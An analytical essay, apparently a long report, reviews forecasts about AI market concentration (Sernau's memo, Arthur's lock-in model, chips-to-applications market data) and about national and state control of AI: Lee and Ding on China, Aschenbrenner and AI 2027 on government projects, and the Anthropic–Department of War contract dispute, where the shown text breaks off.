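In April 2023 a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) names as Luke Sernau, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it.

Sernau thought that free models would win. Meta had given its LLaMA model to researchers, and someone leaked it to the public in March. Outsiders then improved it cheaply with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to it. A typical layer might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, and LoRA can represent the change to that grid with two thin grids totaling 65,536 numbers. Within weeks, one team had trained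 a chatbot for $300 and another team had trained one for $100. In a test of the $100 chatbot, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time.

Sernau predicted that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because everyone was improving its model for free.

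He was right that good models would become cheap. But customers did pay, and OpenAI took in more than $13 billion in 2025. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not Meta, as the companies that could plausibly claim the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years.

The weak point in Sernau's argument was that LoRA made it cheap to adapt a model, but not to train one. The volunteers were building on a model that Meta had paid to train. Vipra and Korinek, who wrote their paper partly as a reply to the memo, agreed with Sernau about competition behind the frontier (the highest capability available). But they saw serious barriers to entry at the frontier itself, and customers' willingness to pay for the best models suggests that they were right to treat it as a separate market.

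Korinek and Vipra have become less confident that the market for the most capable AI models will concentrate. In 2023 they wrote that these models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), they describe "fierce competition among the leading players" and say that economies of scale "may create a tendency" towards concentration.

### Arthur's model: a certain monopoly with an unknown winner

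Musk feared that Google would win, and Sernau bet on open source. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) why the winner can be impossible to predict even when a monopoly is certain. He studied markets with increasing returns, where each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next.

In his model two technologies, A and B, compete for customers. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment.

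Take a symmetric case. Customers value their natural favourite at 2 more than the alternative, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everybody. If B is ahead by *d* adopters, it has gained 0.1 × *d* on A. A customer who naturally prefers A will therefore choose B when

0.1 × *d* > 2, which means *d* > 20

At a lead of 21, everyone chooses the leader, whose lead then grows with every customer. Economists call this lock-in.

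Before lock-in, customers follow their own tastes, so the lead is equally likely to move by one in either direction. This makes it a random walk, like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. The lead is certain to reach 21 eventually for one of the technologies, which then takes over the market. Since the two start level, each has an even chance.

We can also work out how long this takes. If the lead is *D*, the next customer makes it either *D* + 1 or *D* − 1, and the average of the squares of those two numbers is *D*² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by an average of 1 per customer. At lock-in it is 21², or 441, so lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the outcome typically falls from the average, is

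√(⅔ × 441 × 440) ≈ 360

That is nearly as large as the average itself, so the date is very hard to predict.

A forecaster who waits until one side is ahead can do better. If a technology leads by *k*, its chance of winning is (21 + *k*)/42:

| Current lead | Leader's chance of winning | Average number of adoptions still to come before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
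| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 19 | 95% | 80 |

Even a technology almost halfway to lock-in loses about a quarter of the time. Market shares would also give little warning of lock-in. If it came after 441 adoptions, the winner would have 231 customers and the loser 210, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be barely higher than for an even split.

AI markets break several of Arthur's assumptions, most of which he pointed out himself. He assumes that customers choose once and never switch, but someone who uses an AI model can often move to another within days, or pay for two. A lead of 21 customers is permanent only if those customers can't leave, so easy switching makes lock-in much weaker. Lock-in would become stronger again if a company built its daily work around one developer's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

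The model also assumes that each extra adopter adds as much value as the last. Arthur notes that if the benefit levels off, both technologies can survive. Goldstein and Salib argue that the benefit of user data does level off, since each addition helps less. They add that since late 2024 developers have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems, and conversations with customers help very little. They admit that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs in real workplaces.

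In Arthur's model nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can set their prices or pay to help one that has fallen behind catch up. In AI, a leading company can cut its prices to reach lock-in sooner, and an investor like Microsoft can finance a company that is behind.

Finally, customers in Arthur's model arrive one at a time, but a single contract can put an AI model on millions of phones. If customers came in blocks of seven with the same tastes, a lead of three blocks would be a lead of 21 customers. Lock-in would then take nine blocks on average, or 63 customers instead of 441. A few large deals could decide such a market quickly, but the winner would be no easier to predict.

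### Chips, cloud, models and applications in late 2026

Whether any firm has a monopoly depends on which part of the AI industry we look at. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) covers the chain from chips to applications. The table combines its figures with those from Stead and Hobbs and from Goldstein and Salib.

| Layer | Evidence | Is there a monopoly? |
|---|---|---|
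| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, and 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026 | Nearly |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023 | No, but a few companies hold most of it |
| Frontier models | Three or four developers compete at the top, and the lead changes often | No |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Several developers, typically about six months behind the frontier | No |
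| Applications | ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, alongside many rival products | Too early to say |

The two Nvidia figures cover different markets, so they don't show that its share fell. Neither OpenAI's founders nor Sernau predicted that a chip designer would come closest to a monopoly. They made forecasts about the companies that build models, but those companies spent much of the money they raised on chips. Nvidia's position isn't secure, since Google designs its own AI chips and AMD and Intel are trying to catch up.

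A newcomer to cloud computing, the business of renting out processing power, would face enormous costs. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google led this market before ChatGPT existed, so their position is weak evidence that AI creates monopolies.

AI firms compete most strongly on the models themselves. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. In November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, five more than OpenAI's previous record. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals roughly four months of progress. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

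The OECD measures competition by counting the developers that offer the best quality available at some price. It finds that their number rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. The count overstates how many companies can build the most capable models, because a developer can qualify with a mediocre model that is very cheap.

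The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell much faster, about 13-fold a year. Its figure is probably higher because a buyer who needs only a fixed score can keep switching to whichever cheap model now reaches it. Customers' bills may still rise, because agents use far more text per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80 percent and a task needs ten times as much text, the task costs twice as much as before.

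Falling prices don't rule out a future monopoly, because companies may be selling at a loss to drive out their rivals, a risk that Vipra and Korinek raised in 2023. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, twice the figure in March. Yet *The Next Web* reported that in the third quarter the company took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Losses that large could occur in a competitive market or in a race to be the only company left. We will be able to tell which is happening if a major developer drops out, because prices should then rise if its rivals were keeping them low only until it left.

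Applications are the hardest layer to judge. ChatGPT's huge audience gives OpenAI a strong position with consumers, but Google and Microsoft can build AI into search engines and office software that people already use. The OECD warns that default settings, such bundles and exclusive partnerships could tip some markets towards one supplier. It also warns that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected partners, which would favour companies that are already large.

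### Would some market power help?

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, deny that AI models are a natural monopoly. They accept that training is expensive but argue that its cost must be compared with the size of the market. By their rough figures, a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and its customers pay over $10 billion. One company could then serve the whole market for $6 billion, and two companies, each training its own model, could share it for a combined $7 billion. Training the second model adds about 17 percent to the total cost, which customers might happily pay for a choice of products.

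This calculation leaves out most of the research. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for failed experiments and the next model as well as the current one. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the companies' losses mostly to research, development and growth. If research added another $5 billion for each company, the comparison would be $11 billion against $17 billion, and the second company would raise the total by 55 percent.

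Their stronger argument is that followers can copy last year's achievements cheaply. They cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months, while the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves in the same time. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, the best model of eight months ago cost $500 million, and matching it now would cost about $250 million. Matching the best model of sixteen months ago would cost about $62 million. About seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching it with a model whose final training run cost just over $5 million.

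Goldstein and Salib also appeal to how a model's performance depends on compute. An influential 2020 OpenAI study found that a model's prediction error was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A rival with a tenth of the compute would have an error only about 12 percent higher, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. But a small difference in error can mean a large difference in what a model can do, and many customers pay extra for the better model.

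Goldstein and Salib conclude from this that some market power may be good for the public. A company has little reason to spend billions on work it expects rivals to copy at once, which is why governments grant patents, but it also has little reason to improve if it has no rivals. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, are known for work on this trade-off, and Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the best balance. Three or four leaders earn high profits for a few months, then followers offer something similar for much less, so the leaders have to innovate again. They think regulating a leader like a public utility, with official prices and quality standards, would slow this down. They suggest that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing, at least for now.

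Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies are enormous but lack market power. World output grows by 10 percent a year to $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies take in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each, about what Apple or Google earns today. Most of the gains go to other people. Goldstein and Salib still expect such companies to be immensely powerful, even in a competitive market. They also accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, might capture the gains instead.

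The patent comparison supports their general point better than their claim about AI. The best-known evidence that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition comes from a 2005 study of British companies by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, and nobody has measured where AI developers fall on that curve. Vipra and Korinek add that concentration has a different benefit, because a company without close rivals is under less pressure to release a model before it is safe. But they also warn that one fault could affect many businesses if they all depend on the same model.

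The case for waiting depends on followers continuing to catch up. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves, the companies that invested most could gain a lasting lead. A six-month lag would then be a much bigger handicap. The OECD accepts that acting early could hamper innovation, but points out that if regulators wait, a dominant position may be very difficult to undo.

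## Which country: data, chips and the forecast of Chinese leadership

The people who forecast an AI monopoly were mostly thinking of American companies. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist, made a forecast about countries instead. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, he argued that China would gain the most from AI.

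### Lee's case for China

Lee began with deep learning, in which a network of simulated neurons learns patterns from large amounts of data. He considered it the only true breakthrough in AI in 60 years. In *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), an essay adapted from the book, he wrote that AI had moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation. He compared the new era to the time when people were learning to use electricity to light rooms and power trains.

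The book, as quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, says a country at this stage needs abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. Lee thought a large workforce of solid engineers now mattered more than a few elite researchers. China's huge population did much of its shopping and paying by phone, which produced data. In a talk that September, he added that Chinese founders worked twelve hours a day, six or seven days a week, and that their government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. He conceded that America still dominated research, but predicted that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018).

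The book's own forecasts are more detailed. Lee divided AI into four waves and estimated how China and the United States would compare in each five years later. The table uses the figures from *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021), with China's share first.

| Wave | Example | Balance in 2018 | Forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos | Even | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Deciding on loans from a bank's records | United States far ahead | 30–70 |
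| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | Driverless cars and drones | 10–90 | 50–50 |

The simple average of the four forecasts is 55 to 45 in China's favour, a much smaller lead than some reports of Lee's talks suggested. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he expected China to pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years, although in the book he forecasts that the United States will still be well ahead after five.

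These figures are hard to score because they have no unit, such as sales or users. Some look reasonable. By 2023 American companies were copying TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in both countries. But none of the four waves clearly includes software that writes essays and computer code, which had become the centre of the industry by then.

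Lee also expected China and America to leave every other country behind, as Fortune (2018) stressed in its review. This forecast has held up best, since almost all of the strongest models still come from those two countries.

### What language models changed

Lee's premise about discovery was already out of date when his book came out. In June 2017, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. Turning it into ChatGPT took more research and a lot of money, and American laboratories led in both. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023, the year of Lee's deadline, has been American.

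Lee's premise about data failed for a different reason. Data mattered as much as he said, but China's advantage was in a kind that language models hardly needed. China had more records of what people click and buy, which are useful for recommending videos or detecting fraud. Language models learn mainly from text, and a laboratory in California can collect the public web as easily as one in Beijing. English accounts for more than 40 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers have used, and Chinese for about 5 percent.

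Lee's essay mentions that AI needs vast computing power, but compute isn't one of his four building blocks. Leaving it out was understandable in 2018, when a Chinese company could buy as many chips as it could afford. Developers then found that models kept improving with more compute, and the best chips came from a supply chain that the United States could interrupt. In October 2022 the American government barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later officials banned those too. American policy has not been consistent, though, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers.

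American export controls on chips did not stop China from building competitive models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company from Hangzhou, released a model close to the best American ones. The release caused American technology stocks to fall by $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips, so supporters and opponents of the controls both cite the company as evidence.

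DeepSeek had the determined founder and solid engineers that Lee's theory called for, but its funding came from a hedge fund, not the state. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) cites DeepSeek as an example of his claim that the most innovative Chinese firms lack strong political connections. This counts against Lee's premise about government support, at least for frontier research.

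Lee's argument about entrepreneurs has held up better. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, and in 2026 the best Chinese model came first from DeepSeek, then from Z.ai and then from Moonshot. Many of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described open-weight models as a category led by Chinese companies, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July at much lower prices. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

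It is less clear how much power China gets from giving models away. Open weights spread Chinese technology quickly and put pressure on American prices. But anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it, so neither Moonshot nor Beijing can threaten to withdraw it.

American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale", *The Next Web* reported. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters, one American official said the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor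 among several.

The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) defends Moonshot in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an article on whether the new Kimi saved face for Chinese models. The company says K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture, and 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. That timing suggests K3.1 Pro may not have relied on distillation, but one release can't show whether a developer used new methods or outputs it had collected before the defences were strengthened.

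If distillation explains most of China's progress and the defences work, the gap should widen over the next year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, but he blamed export controls as well as the distillation crackdown. A wider gap would therefore not show which had caused it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

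Estimates of the gap differ partly because developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. scaling01 describes three ways of handling this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model and three months behind the June one. A straight line between the two American scores crosses 105 in mid-March, which makes the gap five and a half months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines of this kind.

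CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, also uses fitted lines. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then compares the trends for the two countries. On its published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

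DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 scored within a few points of each other on most of CAISI's mathematics tests, but on a non-public software test DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the outcome, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes the comparison harder to slant.

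Other estimates from 2026 use different yardsticks:

- On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. This is not quite the same question, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.
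- Caixin (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. Past editions took this figure from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If this one did too, and the best models score about 1,500, users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.
- On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro was set to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 in October. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in November, which probably explains most of the change.

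The gap also varies by task. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Most recent estimates put China's lag in general ability at roughly three to nine months. Lee's forecast of Chinese leadership by 2023 was wrong for this kind of AI, but China is much closer than might have been expected of a country cut off from the best chips.

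### Ding's theory: the country that spreads a technology wins

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks reaching the frontier first matters much less than people in this debate assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy faster than its rivals do. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other inventions. To spread it, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or an insurance office, and schools that train them.

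Ding tests this against the older theory of leading sectors, in which the country that dominates the newest industries overtakes the others. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a discussion between Ding and five reviewers of the book, go through his historical cases:

- In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain led because mechanisation spread across many industries, not because it dominated one. Mechanics' institutes helped by teaching engineering in evening lectures.
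- In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and dominated the chemical industry. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and it was the United States that became the leading economy.
- In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and other new industries, but computers spread faster through American business, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

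A further chapter checks the link between software-engineering education and the spread of computers in a larger set of countries.

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. Frey cites Ezra Vogel's 1979 bestseller *Japan as Number One* and says that many scholars and journalists still thought in 1991 that Japan would soon overtake America. They had good evidence, since by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving how companies made things. If success in computing had depended on better hardware and smoother production, as the business historian Alfred Chandler expected, Japan would have been well placed.

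The case doesn't establish Ding's explanation, though, because others fit it too. Frey gives most of the credit to competition. American regulators made IBM sell its software separately from its hardware and broke up the telephone company AT&T, which left room for start-ups, while Japan's looser competition rules protected established groups of companies. David Kang, one of the scholars in the discussion, thinks Japan had too few people.

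Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level, and its total GDP reached 71 percent. The two figures use different prices, since half the population at 85 percent of the income would give only about 43 percent of the total. The 71 percent uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. Ding puts China at about 65 percent today and concludes that it has further to go than Japan did. Adjusted for prices, however, China's economy is already larger than America's. Ding also counts income per head, and by that measure China is much further behind than Japan was.

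Frey also describes an earlier forecast about computers and national power. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first man in space, the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that its economy would overtake America's. The 1961 edition of his textbook put the date between 1984 and 1997, and by 1980 he had moved it to between 2002 and 2012. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers could do the market's work of setting prices. Khrushchev built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but officials directed its research from above. Frey explains the failure with Hayek's argument about local knowledge, which faster calculation did not help planners collect. The Soviet Union collapsed just as computers were transforming other economies.

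Frey concludes that central control suits countries that are catching up, while progress at the frontier requires many independent experiments. He fears that both China and the United States are now moving towards central control, China through the party and America through its largest companies. Part of his evidence was soon out of date. In September 2025 he pointed out that large language models scored only about 5 percent on the ARC reasoning test, but by the following spring GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent on a harder version.

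### What the two theories predict now

Lee and Ding make different forecasts, but both think that using AI matters more than inventing it. So America's lead at the frontier isn't evidence for Ding, whose theory gives that lead little weight. The two disagree about what makes a country good at using AI. Lee emphasises data, ambitious founders and government support, while Ding emphasises the number of people in ordinary companies who know how to apply AI.

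Lee has since narrowed his forecast. According to VentureBeat, he now expects China to dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing within years, while America keeps its lead in research and in AI for businesses. His longer-term forecast, in Caixin's *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead* (2021), is that AI and other new technologies will let China lead the world in science and technology by about 2041.

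Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy, because it has more of the skills needed and its companies have been quicker to adopt software. He doesn't give a date, and general-purpose technologies can take decades to raise productivity, so his theory predicts differences in training and adoption over the next few years, but not necessarily in growth. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides anyone now, because we can't be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can already estimate this from how many kinds of patent mention a technology.

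The best recent evidence on where companies are applying AI fits Lee's narrower forecast. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation study which found that American AI developers concentrate more on software, healthcare, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones more on robotics, driverless vehicles, manufacturing and energy. But RAND counted companies that develop AI, while Ding's theory is about companies that use it. A country could have excellent robot makers and still have hospitals, shops and small factories that hardly use AI.

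China would be a good test of the two theories. If it dominates robotics by 2030 but AI spreads slowly through the rest of its economy, Lee's forecast will have come true, and Ding would expect China to gain little on the United States overall. If ordinary Chinese companies adopt cheap open-weight models faster than American companies adopt expensive closed ones, Ding's forecast about America will look wrong, but his theory could still be right, because it would then favour China. Export controls could slow that adoption, since companies need chips to run models as well as to train them.

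## Government or laboratory: the forecast that states will take control of AI

Lee and Ding both compare whole countries, but private companies own the leading American models. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the race to build AGI would draw in the US national security agencies until they, rather than the companies, ran the effort. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces his outline, which includes the forecast that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".

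### Why the government would step in

Aschenbrenner's argument has five steps:

1. Models keep improving at the pace of recent years, and by about 2027 they can do the work of an AI researcher.
2. Companies set huge numbers of copies to work on AI research, which soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
3. Superintelligence gives the country that has it a decisive military and economic advantage.
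4. Start-ups can't guard anything that valuable. As Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him, he expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.
5. Officials grasp the stakes rather suddenly, as they did with COVID-19 in early 2020, and take charge.

He thought that trusting a start-up with superintelligence was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. But he didn't expect the government to literally nationalise the laboratories. He suggested that it might deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the laboratories might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture.

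In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the main factories and an army general was in charge. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, belongs to its shareholders and competes for contracts. Both arrangements gave the government the weapons it wanted. So even if AI becomes decisive for security, we can't predict from that alone whether the government will own AI development, contract it out to private companies, or buy finished models like any other customer.

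The fourth step has also become weaker. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions and finds only one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. Guarding the laboratories' secrets is less useful if anyone can download a model that is a few months behind. But a few months might still matter a great deal if AI research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

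### The government in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes the government's part in more detail. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a blog post in 2021 forecasting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that post a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the period, though Astral Codex Ten's author also helped write the scenario.

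In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in early 2027. The White House considers nationalising OpenBrain but instead adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October, a leak about a dangerous model causes a public outcry, and the government places officials on a joint committee that oversees the company. It also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. In one of the two endings, the president uses emergency powers to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain remains private throughout, so *AI 2027* predicts that the government and the company will share control without state ownership.

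AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), an assessment of its own scenario, finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario's rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At the slower pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the group expected further delays as computing power and staff grew more slowly. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gives a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84, but the group considers that a worse measure.

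The choice of average affects the political forecast. If the joint committee comes 30 months after publication at the scenario's own pace, it comes after 46 months at 65 percent of that pace (30 ÷ 0.65), or about February 2029, which puts government command just outside Aschenbrenner's window. At 84 percent it comes after 36 months, in spring 2028, well inside the window.

The dates moved again in November 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters all wrote in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

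The report card measures only technical progress, but one of the scenario's political forecasts can now be partly checked. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and over the following year its best researchers merge into a group led by one company. But three rival companies took turns producing the best Chinese model in 2026. The scenario allows some months more for the merger, though there is little public sign that it has begun.

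### The opposite forecast

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected power to move from states to technology companies. In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 article for *Foreign Affairs*, they argued that AI threatens states' position as the main actors in world politics. A few companies control the models and the computing power, and employ most of the people who understand them. The technology also changes faster than legislatures can write laws. Bremmer calls the resulting order "technopolar", meaning technology companies hold some of the powers once reserved for states.

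Bremmer and Suleyman gave no date and didn't expect companies to replace governments altogether. They also wanted governments to respond by bringing companies into new international bodies to regulate AI. Their forecast is therefore partly a warning, and it is harder to score for accuracy.

The war in Ukraine provides a good example for their side. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. A private citizen could block a state's military operation. But Ukraine had no authority over Musk's company, whereas the United States has authority over it and is home to most of the leading AI developers. A dispute between one of those developers and Washington is therefore a much harder test of whether a company can refuse a state.

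### Five kinds of control

Both theories can claim the same event under a word like "nationalisation". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, as a step towards Aschenbrenner's new Manhattan Project. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak. That share would be about $100 billion today, roughly what Stargate's backers planned to invest each year. But private investors are providing the money and will own the buildings, so Bremmer and Suleyman could just as well cite Stargate as proof that companies now spend on a scale that only states once could.

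It helps to separate five kinds of control:

- **Ownership.** The government holds enough of a company to decide who runs it. The stake of about 10 percent that it took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 doesn't qualify, because it came without a seat on the board.
- **Command.** Officials can order a company to train, change, hand over or stop a model, whoever owns the company.
- **Licensing.** A company needs permission to train or release a model, but decides for itself what to build.
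- **Procurement pressure.** The government uses its purchases, or the threat of ending them, to change how a company behaves.
- **Ordinary regulation.** AI companies have to obey general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

A project is a "government AGI project" in any useful sense only if the government owns or commands it. If the other three counted as well, Aschenbrenner's forecast would have been true before he made it, since AI companies already had to obey consumer law. Burnham made his forecast similarly easy to fulfil when he counted rules on wages and banking as steps towards state control of industry.

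Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts he checked were on course, but most of the political prescriptions were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and export controls had been loosened.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had meanwhile come close to using command. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.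 These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or switch off a model the department had already installed.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

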